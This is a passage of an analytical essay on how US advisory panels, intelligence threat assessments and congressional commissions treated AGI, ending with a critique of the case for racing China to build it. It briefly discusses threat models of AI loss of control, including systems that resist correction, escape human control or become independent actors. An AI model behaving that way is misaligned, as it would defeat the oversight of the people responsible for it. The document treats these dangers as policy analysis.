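JASON did not consider AlphaGo a breakthrough in general machine cognition, though its victory over a Go champion was the obvious objection to the claim that AGI was not advancing. The panel quoted a 1997 New York Times article which predicted that such a victory would mean AI was "truly beginning to become as good as the real thing". But the panel based its judgment on how the program worked. AlphaGo used deep networks to judge positions quickly, searched through a huge number of possible moves, and improved by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns which ones raise its score.

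It saw a precedent in Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. People had thought chess required subtle human strategy, and it fell to a special-purpose machine with a very fast search. Go had fallen to a cleverer combination of the same sort. (Officials in China took the match more seriously.)

The panel was right that AlphaGo was narrow. The program could play only Go, and NITRD also classed it as narrow because applying it to a wider range of problems would have needed a lot of re-engineering. Examining how the program worked was a better approach than being impressed by its result. But the panel also drew a problematic general rule, formally finding that AI's successes kept shifting the boundary between existing AI and AGI, and would continue to do so. If officials reclassify every success as narrow once a machine has achieved it, they cannot treat any success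 as a warning that AGI is getting closer.

The panel used a street scene with an accordion player to illustrate what was still out of reach. Computer vision could pick out each person, estimate their posture and recognise that one was playing the instrument. It could not discuss whether a passer-by was about to put money in the musician's tip bag. That would require knowing that street musicians play for money, that only a minority of passers-by give any, and how people look when they are about to give.

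JASON wrote that there was "no clear, bright line" between what machines could already do and what seemed to need general intelligence, even though the tip bag example made AGI look far away. It thought it "by no means impossible" that a future data set, covering enough of what people do, would let deep learning discuss the tip bag plausibly. This is close to what happened, since models trained on text and images from the web can now talk sensibly about such a picture. The panel had identified a route from deep learning to broader intelligence a few pages after writing that deep learning might affect AGI "only modestly", but it did not follow the idea up in its findings.

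### What the armed forces needed

The claim about military needs rested on the Third Offset Strategy, a Pentagon plan to gain a technological advantage over near-equal rivals. The first two offsets were nuclear weapons and precision-guided munitions. The strategy's five main elements were learning systems that could react faster than people, joint decision making by people and machines, technical help for soldiers in combat, cooperation between crewed and uncrewed vehicles, and autonomous weapons that could operate under cyber and electronic attack. JASON wrote that ordinary AI would supply the technology for all five and that none depended on advances in AGI.

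Much of this reasoning was correct. A drone that must find its target while the enemy jams its radio needs a small, fast, reliable program, and unrelated abilities would not improve it. The reasoning is weakest for joint decision making, because staff work mixes reading, writing, planning and arguing, which suits a general model better than a set of specialised ones. DARPA had run into this problem a decade earlier with its office assistant.

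The larger problem is that the argument is nearly circular. Planners write strategies around technology they expect to have, so a strategy written when everyone believed AGI was decades away was bound not to depend on it. That is weak evidence of how much AGI would matter if somebody built it. The panel conceded elsewhere that AGI's importance to the Pentagon would be "self-evident" if the technology advanced significantly.

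The panel also did not discuss what would happen if a rival state built AGI first. The report's table of contents lists a section on "Signatures and Technological Surprise", but in the body that section is titled "Optimizations" and covers ways to make networks run more efficiently. The panel may have planned to cover surprise and dropped it, or the old heading may be a leftover. The panel had also asked for no secret material. All its briefings were unclassified, most came from academics, and none covered the Pentagon's development programmes.

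### A modest portfolio

JASON concluded that AGI was "at most a small part" of AI's relevance to the defence mission. The panel recommended that the Pentagon keep its AGI portfolio modest and give significant support to AI that augments human abilities, which it thought much more promising.

This advice did less harm to spending decisions than its reasoning might suggest. In 2016 a grant for AGI research would often have gone to cognitive architectures or to systems modelled on biology, the approach of DARPA's BICA programme. Neither produced today's general models, which came out of deep learning. The panel's first recommendation was that the Pentagon invest in the fastest-moving areas of AI, including deep learning, and keep a staff of experts to track them, so an official who followed it closely would have anticipated language models.

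Pessimism about machines does not fully explain the panel's confidence, because the panel was too optimistic about self-driving cars. Its summary described them as held back less by technology than by policy, although a later chapter expected military ground vehicles to take at least a decade of hard work. Engineers struggled with self-driving technology for years afterward. The panel could already watch these cars on the road, while the general system it underrated existed only as a training exercise with sentences.

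Dismissing AGI hurt planning. If AGI was a small part of the mission, nobody had to ask which decisions the Pentagon would hand to a broadly capable machine, how it would test one, or what it would do if a private company built one first. The White House council at least wanted someone to watch for general AI and report to senior officials.

The council's report belongs at step 2 of the priority scale because it recommended monitoring and long-term research. It named a subcommittee to do the monitoring, but it falls short of step 3 because the job was to follow AI as a whole and had no deadline or budget. JASON's study belongs at step 1 because it named AGI, gave reasons for setting it aside and left only a modest research portfolio. The instructions from the Pentagon's research office called for a science of general intelligence, which puts them at step 2, one step above the advice the office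 received.

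## The National Security Commission on AI and the turn to competition with China

In the two years after JASON's report, the Pentagon concentrated on narrow AI, much as the panel had advised. In 2017 it set up Project Maven, which used software to find and track objects in video and spare analysts hours of watching screens. In June 2018 it created the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) to spread similar tools through the armed forces. The Pentagon's 2018 AI strategy, released in summary in February 2019, gave the JAIC a leading role. The *Interim Report* (2019) of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) lists the JAIC's first projects, which covered logistics, disaster relief, cyber operations, manoeuvre and firepower, office processes and health care for troops. Specialised software could help with each of these jobs, and none required AGI.

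Congress created the commission in the defence act for fiscal 2019, with a broad brief to recommend how the United States should advance AI for its security and defence. The *Preface* to its final report lists "the future evolution of AI" among the subjects Congress told it to examine. The act's definition of AI included systems "designed to think or act like a human", so the commissioners could have made AGI a central question, but they were much more interested in whether the United States would stay ahead of China.

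### The commissioners

Members of Congress and the secretaries of defence and commerce chose the 15 commissioners, as The Washington Times (2021) reported. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission. The vice chair was Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary who had championed the Third Offset Strategy. The members included senior figures from Oracle, Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services. The commission started work in March 2019 and submitted its final report on 1 March 2021 after a unanimous vote, according to Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021).

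Like other advisory bodies, the commission could only make recommendations, but it wrote draft laws and executive orders to go with them. It sent Congress proposals throughout its two years, and Congress put some of them into the defence act for fiscal 2021 before the final report came out.

### What the commission wrote about AGI

The commission wrote very little about AGI. Its interim report had one paragraph on the subject, which described AGI as the goal of building systems that can "perform all of the same intellectual tasks as humans". The commission called the date of AGI's arrival "widely debated" and listed things machines still did badly, such as using common sense and applying what they had learned on one task to another. It supported dealing responsibly with narrow systems "rather than focusing on AGI in the near term", and expected this to prepare the government for more autonomous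 machines later.

The only work cited in that paragraph is *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of machines far more capable than people. The commission used it to support its list of machines' shortcomings and did not mention the dangers. Elsewhere it wrote that AI's effects could range from benign to "potentially, existentially threatening", but the examples that followed were facial recognition and faked videos.

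NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* of January 2021 went a little further. Under the heading "Toward More General Artificial Intelligence", it describes AGI as a goal of extending AI "beyond narrow, vertical wedges of expertise". This definition is looser than the one from 2019, because a machine could meet it without matching people at everything. The commission noted a debate over whether general AI would need specific breakthroughs or would come from gradually widening machines' skills. It said that general AI, if it came, would have an "enormous impact economically, socially, and in terms of security". It considered breakthroughs "decades away and in no way guaranteed", but said the country "should not shy away from studying, analyzing, and working to achieve" systems with more human-like capabilities.

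The interim report belongs at step 1 of the priority scale because it names AGI and sets it aside. The final report reaches step 2 because of that last sentence, which specifies no agency, budget or date. The passage's position in the report also suggests that it mattered little to the commission. It appears in a survey of AI research before the first chapter, and the published version of the survey, NSCAI's *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, keeps the same heading. The commission put its main recommendations in the 16 chapters that follow, none of which is about general AI.

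The commission gave no source for "decades away", and to show that some groups were pursuing general AI, it cited two web articles that listed leading companies. The same draft had better evidence two pages earlier, where the commission observed that five years before, few people would have predicted systems whose writing was almost indistinguishable from a person's, and cited OpenAI's 2020 paper on the language model GPT-3. A table of current uses of AI then lists this progress under "natural language understanding", with separate rows for prediction, planning and computer vision. The commission thus classified it as progress in one speciality, but the examples in the language row are answering questions, composing text and writing computer code, and GPT-3's ability to do all three was a sign of growing generality.

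GPT-3 made many mistakes, and the commissioners had good reason to write that even the best systems lacked common sense. Although this was grounds for doubting GPT-3's reliability, it didn't justify calling the system narrow.

### The case for urgency

The commission's main argument started from the expectation that AI would spread through every industry and make the countries that used it best richer, and therefore more powerful. The commission also expected AI to cut the time for some military decisions from minutes to seconds, leaving armed forces without it unable to defend themselves against drone swarms or automated cyberattacks. China had published a plan in 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030 and backed it with state money, and the commission thought it could overtake the United States within a decade. Because American companies were competing for customers rather than pursuing national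 goals, the commission concluded that the government would have to take a larger part.

None of this depended on how general AI became, which helps to explain why the commission and JASON drew such different lessons from AlphaGo. JASON had judged the program by how it worked, while the commission cared about how governments had reacted. It thought the victory at Go had "shocked other nations into action" but had not affected Americans in the same way.

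Part of the commission's argument was that a few companies come to dominate online platforms, because a company with more users collects more data, which improves its algorithms and products and attracts still more users. If those companies were Chinese, the commission warned, China would gain other countries' data and the power to coerce them. But in 2019 the commission had been sceptical that more data would bring such an advantage. It wrote that large stores of data would bring diminishing returns, and that China's data might be very useful for understanding Chinese shoppers but not for much else.

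The final report's best-known demand, which Schmidt and Work made in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, was that the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies must be "AI-ready" by 2025. For the department, according to the chapter summaries in NSCAI's *The Final Report*, this meant having the foundations for widespread use of AI in place by then. Much of the difficulty was getting bureaucratic approval. In an example from the interim report, developers who write a program in two weeks might then wait more than six months for permission to share the necessary data, up to a year for permission to run the program on an existing network, and several more months for software updates.

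The commission also wanted intelligence agencies to aim to fully automate many tasks by 2030, according to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*. Narrow tools might meet that target, though a general model would suit the work better.

Schmidt and Work asked for $40 billion, which they called a "modest down payment", to expand federal AI research, and perhaps $35 billion to revive American chip manufacturing. They expected total federal spending to reach hundreds of billions of dollars. According to Defense One's *US Unprepared for AI Competition with China, Commission Finds*, the commission wanted annual research funding outside defence to reach $32 billion by 2026. The government had requested $973 million for AI research outside defence in fiscal 2020.

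The commission made its request for chips because one plant, across 110 miles of water from China, made most of the world's most advanced chips. It wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of its rivals in microelectronics. In 2019 it had also recommended export controls on chipmaking machines, provided that allies joined, because about 90% of that industry was in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands.

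### Testing and nuclear weapons

The commission knew that speed could conflict with safety. In the interim report it raised much the same problems with verifying neural networks as JASON had in 2017. It recommended basic research into testing, and in the final report it devoted a chapter to "justified confidence", the idea that officials should have good grounds for trusting a system before they use it.

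But the commission also wrote that technical hurdles must not become "excuses for inaction", and that the armed forces could benefit from fielding some systems early and improving them in use. Its draft recommends a basketball coach's motto, "be quick, but don't hurry". This is reasonable advice for software that predicts when a lorry will need repairs, since mistakes do little harm and engineers can learn from them. It would be dangerous advice for a system that could do serious harm the first time it failed, and the motto gives officials no way to distinguish the two cases.

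The commission was more definite about nuclear weapons. In 2019 it was considering whether the United States, China, Russia and others could agree to ban the use of AI to authorise a nuclear launch. It doubted that anyone could verify such an agreement but thought a shared norm might still be worth having. In its final report, it urged the US government to affirm publicly that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China.

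The interim report also suggested that American and Chinese researchers meet to discuss AI safety, starting with the areas where AI posed unacceptable risks of "escalation or loss of control". The commission did not define "loss of control", but its discussion of accidents indicates what it meant. It described brittle systems failing in unfamiliar conditions, people relying on them too much, and several systems reacting to one another with catastrophic results. In these cases, machines malfunction or act too fast for their operators. The commission did not discuss a capable system that resists correction, the case that most worries researchers who expect AGI.

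### Was there a race?

The commission always took the race for granted. Congress had asked it how to advance AI, and its *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020) described its purpose as speeding up American efforts to "win the AI competition". In 2021 Schmidt and Work wrote that the country should "embrace" that competition because it would speed up innovation.

The interim report records that some technologists and ethicists told the commission the United States should slow down or give up military AI, because they feared a catastrophic accident or instability in a crisis, or thought such weapons immoral. The commission replied that states almost always use new technology to pursue power, and that rivals had already chosen to do so. It added that "inaction on AI development raises as many ethical challenges as AI deployment", since better systems might save soldiers' lives and spare civilians.

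That reply is a fairly strong argument against giving up military AI unilaterally, but a weaker one against slowing down, because a country with a lead can delay somewhat and still be ahead. Much of the commission's own evidence suggested that the United States had a lead. The interim report counts more than 2,000 American AI start-ups, twice as many as in the nearest competitor, and finds that about 80% of foreign computer scientists who earned doctorates in the United States stayed there. Schmidt told reporters in March 2021 that "we are ahead but that they are catching up".

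There was evidence that China was catching up. One study cited in 2019 predicted that Chinese researchers would overtake Americans in the most-cited 1% of AI papers by 2025. The evidence for the stronger claim, that China was "already an AI peer" in some areas, was less independent. The only source NSCAI cited for it in the draft was a 2020 paper Schmidt had co-written.

The commission also recognised that competition can make AI less safe, but saw this mainly as a problem with other countries. It warned that some states might lower their standards and field systems before they were ready, and worried that China and Russia would not test as rigorously as the United States. It said less about whether its own deadline of 2025 would put the same pressure on American officers.

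Other critics objected to the commission's membership and its secrecy. Defense One noted that four large technology companies had seats on a body recommending heavy public spending on technology. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, had sued, and a judge ordered the commission to open its meetings and records to the public. Eric Horvitz, the commissioner from Microsoft, replied that the commission had consulted academics and civil society groups, and that he had abstained from work on the government's relations with the private sector. His abstention dealt with the most direct conflict of interest, but the companies would also benefit if the commission persuaded the government to spend more on AI.

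In *Letter from the Executive Director*, Bajraktari described talks with hundreds of people and near-consensus that AI is enormously powerful, that the country urgently needs to invest more in it, and that democratic principles should guide its use. Someone could accept all three points and still doubt that the United States was in a race with China.

### From competition in AI to competition for AGI

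The commission deferred the question of AGI, but it made the question easier for others to take up. It got officials used to the idea that leadership in AI decides national power, that China is the rival, and that the government should pay for chips and research on a large scale. Some people who came to believe that AGI was near then applied the same argument to it. In November 2024 another congressional commission called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, as MeriTalk reported. The Special Competitive Studies Project's *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2025), a think tank's memo to the president, proposed "moonshot" programmes.

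The change of technology matters because the commission had described a different kind of competition. NSCAI's *Executive Summary* states that the race for AI supremacy "is not like the space race to the moon". The commission expected the advantage to go to whoever first put AI to use in thousands of applications, and thought that using AI well would take years of organisational work even after the science was settled. It wrote that AI was "not hidden in a top secret Manhattan Project", since the main algorithms were public and any country could download them.

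A crash programme makes most sense if the first country to reach a definite goal gains an advantage that others cannot overcome. The commission did not claim that this was true of AI in general, and it did not consider whether AGI might be an exception.

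## AI and AGI in US intelligence forecasts and threat assessments

Unlike the commission on AI, which could recommend any policy, intelligence agencies only assess threats. Their main public account of those threats is the annual threat assessment, which the Director of National Intelligence presents to Congress. A law for fiscal 2021 now requires it. ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) covers the "most direct, serious threats" to the United States, mainly over the coming year.

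The National Intelligence Council, the ODNI office that coordinates the annual assessment, also publishes *Global Trends*, a series of forecasts that look about twenty years ahead. Speculative technologies fit more easily into such long-range forecasts. But inclusion in the annual assessment is better evidence that AI is a priority, because AI competes for space there with missiles, terrorists and drug cartels.

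### Two meanings of "AI threat"

Officials who call AI a threat can mean two things. They may mean that a hostile government or a criminal gang will use AI as a tool, to write malware, guide missiles or fake a politician's voice. Or they may mean that AI is dangerous in its own right, because even without an enemy it could cause accidents, put people out of work or act in ways its operators cannot correct.

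A country that fears a rival's AI has reason to build better AI first and to keep advanced chips away from the rival. But if the danger lies in the technology itself, as with loss of control, building it faster could bring the harm sooner, and an American system could do as much damage as a Chinese one.

Some cases are mixed. If an enemy feeds false data to an AI system that runs part of the American power grid, the enemy is to blame, but the attack works only because the system is easy to fool.

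### The assessments from 2016 to 2025

By February 2016, when James Clapper was Director of National Intelligence, the *Worldwide Threat Assessment of the US Intelligence Community* had a separate passage on AI (Clapper, 2016). It grouped AI with other new technologies, which SoS-VO's *Cybersecurity America's Greatest Threat* lists as the Internet of Things, foreign data science, and augmented and virtual reality. Schneier, in *The 2016 National Threat Assessment*, called the choice of topics "no surprise", given what other officials had been saying.

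The Hill's *Intelligence chief warns of threats from AI* quoted Clapper on five consequences of wider AI use: greater vulnerability to cyberattack, difficulty identifying who was responsible for an attack, better foreign weapons and intelligence systems, accidents, and unemployment. Clapper also worried that people might not notice when someone had disrupted or deceived an AI system. The Next Web (2016) reported that he pointed to problems automated trading had already caused in the stock market.

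He spent much less time on AI in person. His opening remarks, transcribed in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Emerging United States Defense Challenges and Worldwide Threats* (2017), contain one sentence on AI, about computers that would make autonomous decisions and might disrupt labour markets. He then covered terrorism, nuclear weapons, heroin and a dozen regional conflicts, and ended by calling the whole speech a "litany of doom".

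Clapper's successor, Dan Coats, at first repeated the concern about jobs. Digital Watch's *AI featured in the annual threat assessment of the US intelligence community* describes one of his assessments, from 2017 or 2018, which listed AI among several technologies that could disrupt labour markets and were likely to outpace regulation. Coats also expected new technology to help adversaries build weapons that could strike "farther, faster, and harder".

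The January 2019 assessment had a paragraph headed "Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy", in which Coats expected a global race to produce "highly capable, application-specific AI systems", as quoted in NDU Press' *2019 DNI Worldwide Threat Assessment*. "Application-specific" means narrow AI, so the analysts had considered how general the systems would be and did not expect the race to produce AGI soon. But Coats also predicted that people would trust AI systems with more and more decisions, and warned that several advanced systems might interact in unexpected ways, leading to economic miscalculation or surprise on the battlefield. The commission on AI described much the same danger later that year.

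Coats did not include that warning in his opening statement to senators, which the Senate Intelligence Committee (2019) printed in its hearing record. He said that AI and other advances were changing "our way of life", but that adversaries were also investing heavily in them.

The 2024 and 2025 assessments also focused mainly on adversaries' use of AI, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). In 2024 the agencies described AI as "moving into its industrial age". They mentioned economic disruption, but paid more attention to new chemical weapons, faked content, and governments that might use generative AI to pursue their critics abroad. In 2025 they wrote about Russia's use of AI against drones and China's national strategy to become the most influential AI power by 2030. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, put China's AI ambition near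 the top of its report on the 2025 assessment, after Taiwan and cyberattacks.

The table sorts the harms named in each edition by whether they involve an adversary. The last column gives AGI's place on the priority scale.

| Edition | Harm through an adversary | Harm without one | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Cyberattacks, attacks that are hard to trace, better foreign weapons and spying | Accidents, unemployment | Probably 0 |
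| 2017 or 2018 | Faster and longer-range weapons | Disrupted labour markets | Probably 0 |
| 2019 | Faked images, audio and video | Unexpected interactions between AI systems | 0 |
| 2024 | Chemical weapons, faked content, surveillance and repression | Economic disruption | Probably 0 |
| 2025 | Chinese leadership in AI, Russian deepfakes and battlefield systems | None prominent | Probably 0 |
| 2026 | Chinese leadership in AI, erosion of US military and economic advantages | Autonomous systems outside human control | 0 |

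### The 2026 assessment

ODNI published the next assessment on 18 March 2026. It covered AI and quantum computing in a section called "Technological Challenges", after threats to the homeland and before those from wars, space weapons, cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. ODNI called AI a "defining technology for the 21st century" that enables machines to simulate human learning, comprehension, problem solving, creativity and autonomy. In 2019 the analysts had written only of imitating "aspects of human cognition". The longer list is a fairly good description of AGI, but ODNI applied it to all AI, and the assessment did not mention AGI or superintelligence.

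ODNI described China as the most capable competitor and repeated that China aimed to displace the United States as the global leader by 2030. It listed China's strengths as a large pool of talent, extensive data, government money and a growing number of foreign partnerships, which together let China spread AI quickly at home and abroad. ODNI also wrote that leading in AI gave the United States "first-mover advantage", but did not explain what that advantage was or how long it would last, which matters a good deal in deciding how fast to go.

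The agencies reported that armed forces had already used AI in recent wars to influence targeting and speed up decisions. They called this a significant shift in the nature of modern warfare, but also wrote that the fundamental principles of warfare were unchanged. They expected AI to help design weapons and to make uncrewed vehicles more autonomous. In Ukraine, both sides used remotely operated and autonomous weapons, and each devised new measures and countermeasures within weeks.

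Two sentences dealt with control. In the first, ODNI called it essential that "humans maintain control of the machines and how AI is used". The second followed a list of military and intelligence uses, including helping analysts make sense of huge data sets and come up with new ideas. ODNI wrote that these uses carried risks, and that people would need to engineer the systems carefully to reduce the "risk of AI autonomy before they are broadly deployed".

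The list before that second sentence includes things American agencies do, so ODNI was warning about American systems as well as foreign ones, and therefore about AI as a danger in itself. Its advice to fix the problem before deployment came late for targeting, which the same paragraph described as already under way.

The Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, used stronger language before the Senate Intelligence Committee. *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI* (Gabbard, 2026) refers to "machines that may threaten to autonomously violate the interests of the American people". She began by telling the senators that she was giving the intelligence community's assessment, not her own opinions. The head of Britain's MI5 had also warned publicly about AI systems that might escape human control.

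Gabbard's prepared text, which ODNI released in *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), had the same warning but also included China's aim of leading by 2030, which she left out when she spoke. It also stated that AI adoption at scale posed risks "even if China does completely overtake the U.S.", a clause that is probably missing the word "not". Either way, the sentence separates the risks of using AI from the question of who is ahead. At the hearing, Gabbard called those risks "serious". These changes may not mean much, since speakers cut and adjust their scripts for many reasons.

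The agencies treated AI as a possible source of harm but said very little about it. They did not describe how people might lose control, name a kind of system that worried them, or estimate how likely any of it was. Elsewhere in the assessment, they estimated that al-Qaeda had between 15,000 and 28,000 members and that the number of missiles threatening the country would increase from about 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035. The sentences on human control are closer to advice than to intelligence. Gabbard's sentence is also ambiguous, since "machines" that violate American interests could be an enemy's autonomous drones working as designed.

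### Why adversaries get most of the space

In the foreword to the assessment, ODNI described part of its job as giving early warning of changes in "adversary intent and capabilities". An analyst with that task looks for somebody who wants to do harm, then estimates whether they can. A California company that trains a model for paying customers has no hostile intent, so an analyst using this method has no reason to write about it, even if the model later proves hard to control.

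Legal limits have the same effect. At the 2019 hearing, a senator asked General Paul Nakasone, head of the National Security Agency, whether the agencies could have produced two outside studies of Russian influence campaigns on American social media. Nakasone replied that the researchers had worked with social media companies in a way that was "outside our authorities". Many of the leading AI developers are American too, and the agencies would probably face similar limits in examining a danger that arose inside one of them.

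Accounts of AI incidents tend to name a foreign adversary even when the original statement did not. Gabbard told the senators that in August 2025 "cyber actors" had used an AI tool to extort governments, hospitals, emergency services and religious institutions. She did not name a country, but Defense One's article on the hearing called it a "China-run" operation.

Past mistakes may also make analysts reluctant to speculate about AGI, which does not exist yet. Clapper reminded senators in 2016 that his "fingerprints" were on the October 2002 estimate, which wrongly concluded that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, and said the agencies now approached such judgements with "institutional humility".

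But the format does not rule the subject out, because the assessments also cover threats that need no hostile actor. The 2019 assessment warned that the world was vulnerable to the next flu pandemic, and the 2026 one mentioned the accidental release of pathogens. GAO, the audit office of Congress, reviewed more than 210 threats that ODNI and three departments had identified. It sorted the long-range ones into four categories, including dual-use technologies, which have both civilian and military uses, and adversaries' political and military advances.

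Quantum computing is an even better precedent. No country has built a quantum computer that can break today's encryption, yet ODNI gave such a machine a name, explained which secrets it would expose, listed the remaining engineering problems and acknowledged that the timing was unclear. ODNI could have covered AGI the same way in a few paragraphs, though they would have been harder to write. Cryptographers know which codes a quantum computer would break, whereas experts still disagree about what would count as AGI and what it would do. Analysts usually assess capability and intent, and this method might also suit loss of control better than it first appears, because two of the conditions in the *International AI Safety Report* are capability and propensity, which is close to intent.

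### What critics found missing

Published criticism of the 2026 assessment was mostly about adversaries. Defense One reported that ODNI had given AI far more prominence than in the two previous years but said almost nothing about AI in disinformation, election interference or the advance of autocracy. Those uses had come up repeatedly at the 2024 hearing. The CIA's director said that threat actors in the Arabian Peninsula had made AI videos to inspire lone attackers, and a State Department official warned that generative AI would make election interference easier for groups with few resources. The article linked the omission to the Trump administration's dismantling of programmes against misinformation.

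That explanation is plausible but unproven. Gabbard said that the assessment followed the priorities in the president's National Security Strategy. Politics can therefore affect which dangers an assessment includes, so a topic's disappearance from one year to the next is poor evidence that analysts have stopped worrying about it.

*What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* (Montgomery and Yang, 2026) approved of the assessment's technology section because it treated AI and quantum computing as "force multipliers" for adversaries. Montgomery and Yang, who work at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, objected that the agencies hedged on cyber operations already under way and on the most likely crisis over Taiwan, and so continued to underestimate America's enemies. *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment* (Kozlowskyj, 2026) saw a structural shift toward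 treating AI, quantum computing and advanced chips as the main components of national power, and expected it to put pressure on the government to reconsider its research budget cuts.

These readers wanted more detail about how hostile states use AI, or more money to stay ahead of them. The two sentences on human control deserved more scrutiny. If the director of national intelligence believes that machines may autonomously violate Americans' interests, legislators could reasonably ask which machines might do so and what the agencies are doing to find out.

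### AGI on the priority scale

AGI stays at step 0 throughout the series, as far as the public texts show. The 2019 paragraph on AI forecast application-specific systems, and the 2026 assessment did not mention AGI. The passages that reporters quoted from the 2016, 2024 and 2025 editions do not describe a system like AGI. The 2026 warnings about loss of control do not clearly justify a higher step, because people can lose control of a fairly narrow system and ODNI did not connect the danger to machines becoming more general.

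Classified versions may differ from the public ones. In the foreword to the 2026 assessment, the National Intelligence Council offers policymakers more information in a classified setting.

The public silence is still surprising, because in October 2016 the White House's AI subcommittee, on which ODNI had a seat, recommended watching other countries for milestones on the way to general AI, which is plainly a job for intelligence agencies. Almost ten years later, ODNI's public assessment of China's progress contained no such milestones. Congress had by then reached step 3 with its order to the Pentagon, but the analysts who brief legislators were still publicly at step 0.

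## The argument for racing to AGI and the case against it

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) called for a crash programme to build AGI, while the intelligence agencies were still leaving AGI out of their public threat assessments. Congress created the USCC in 2000, and it reports each year on how economic ties with China affect American security. All 12 commissioners voted for its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which puts AGI first among its 32 recommendations.

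### What the commission asked for

The commission wanted Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and ..." AGI. It defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" that would also "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The first part of this definition includes machines that only match people in every domain, while the second part describes something close to what researchers usually call superintelligence. The definition therefore left it unclear which of the two Congress would be funding.

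USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the chapter that makes the case for racing, recommends two measures. One is broad authority for the executive branch to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the money to pay for them. The other is a "DX rating" for goods that the AI industry needs. Under the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, the US government can require suppliers to fill its rated orders ahead of others, and DX is the higher of the two ratings. A manufacturer with a DX order for electrical transformers would have to fill it before its commercial orders and most of its military ones.

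The commission named no budget, deadline or lead agency. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, told Axios (2025) that it had left those decisions to the executive branch. He expected the government to contract with AI companies, as he said it had with industry for the atomic bomb and the moon landings. The recommendation is at step 3 of the priority scale because the commission asked for money and a task for the defence secretary, although it had no power to order either.

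### The evidence about China

Another commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". The report does little to support this, and mentions AGI only where it recommends the American programme. Its evidence is about AI in general: the 2017 plan to lead the world by 2030, more than $150 billion of state-led investment in semiconductors since 2014, and new AI degrees at over 300 universities. The commission also cited a sample of almost 2,000 Chinese military contracts from 2020, of which 119 were for AI. The largest group of AI contracts was for autonomous vehicles, which are narrow AI.

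Much of the evidence in the same chapter suggests that the United States was comfortably ahead. Chinese firms were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips. Three American companies had 67% of the world's cloud computing market, while the three largest Chinese companies had roughly 8%. Alibaba's chairman thought Chinese AI developers were at least two years behind. The chapter refers to a product called "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and describes OpenAI, a company, as "a closed model". These small slips suggest that the commission did not have an AI specialist check the chapter containing its top recommendation.

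The Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that Eric Schmidt founded after the commission on AI closed, gave more direct evidence in its January 2025 memo to the president. The memo named two Beijing institutes that openly aimed at AGI, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, and pointed out that the United States had no named national programme. This shows that some Chinese scientists wanted AGI and had institutional support, but not that there was a national race. By the same test, the United States was racing in 2005, when DARPA paid for the BICA designs.

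The think tank wanted several "moonshots" at once, arguing that AGI was "not a pure hardware game" and so the country could pursue more than one. One would be a computing cluster on a military base near Washington, with a general in charge, as in Operation Warp Speed, the programme to speed up Covid vaccines. A steering committee, modelled on the committee of scientists that launched American work on radar and the atomic bomb in 1940, would have six months to start the work. The memo also proposed that the National Security Council prepare options to "destroy, disrupt, or delay" AGI systems that other countries used against the United States.

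### The argument in full

Neither body set out its reasoning step by step, but the case for a crash programme seems to need five claims:

1. AGI is feasible soon.
2. Whoever has it first gains a decisive and lasting advantage.
3. China is trying to get it first.
4. A state programme would get the United States there faster than its companies would get there anyway.
5. The winner can control what it has built.

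If each of the five claims in the argument for racing has a 70% chance of being true, and the claims are independent, the whole argument has only about a 17% chance of being true. Supporters can fairly answer that governments guard against much less likely disasters, and that a Chinese monopoly on AGI would be a disaster for the United States. This answer works only if racing doesn't make a disaster more likely, and critics mainly object that it would.

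### Is AGI close?

The commission gave no forecast. The Special Competitive Studies Project expected "the next level of AGI" within the year, citing a blog post by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who had an interest in saying so.

Luong (2026), a member of the USCC's own staff, gave reasons in *Two Loops* to doubt that AGI was near. Each generation of models needed ever more computing power for incremental gains, and on some tasks small models did about as well as large ones. But Luong also reported that developers had found ways to improve models without making them bigger. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) noted in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that OpenAI's o3 model scored 25% on a very hard mathematics test on which its predecessor, released months before, had scored 2%. Models have become much more capable since then, so the claim that AGI is near looks stronger now than when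 the commission relied on it.

If AGI is two or three years away, companies might well build it before a new state programme is ready. Congress would have to pass a law, and officials would have to hire staff and arrange sites and power. Kuiken's plan to pay existing companies would avoid some of this delay, but the programme would also add less to what those companies are already doing.

### Would being first be decisive?

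Jim Mitre, a vice president of the research organisation RAND, told a Senate subcommittee in March 2025 that AGI posed five hard problems for national security. His testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), drew on a paper he had written with a RAND colleague, Joel Predd, the month before. AGI might suddenly yield a "wonder weapon", gradually shift the balance of power, help amateurs make dangerous weapons, or become an independent actor, and the pursuit of it might make the world less stable. Only the wonder weapon clearly favours whoever develops AGI first. Mitre's example was an AI equivalent to a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of human ones, which might find enough vulnerabilities in an enemy's networks to allow a "splendid first cyber strike".

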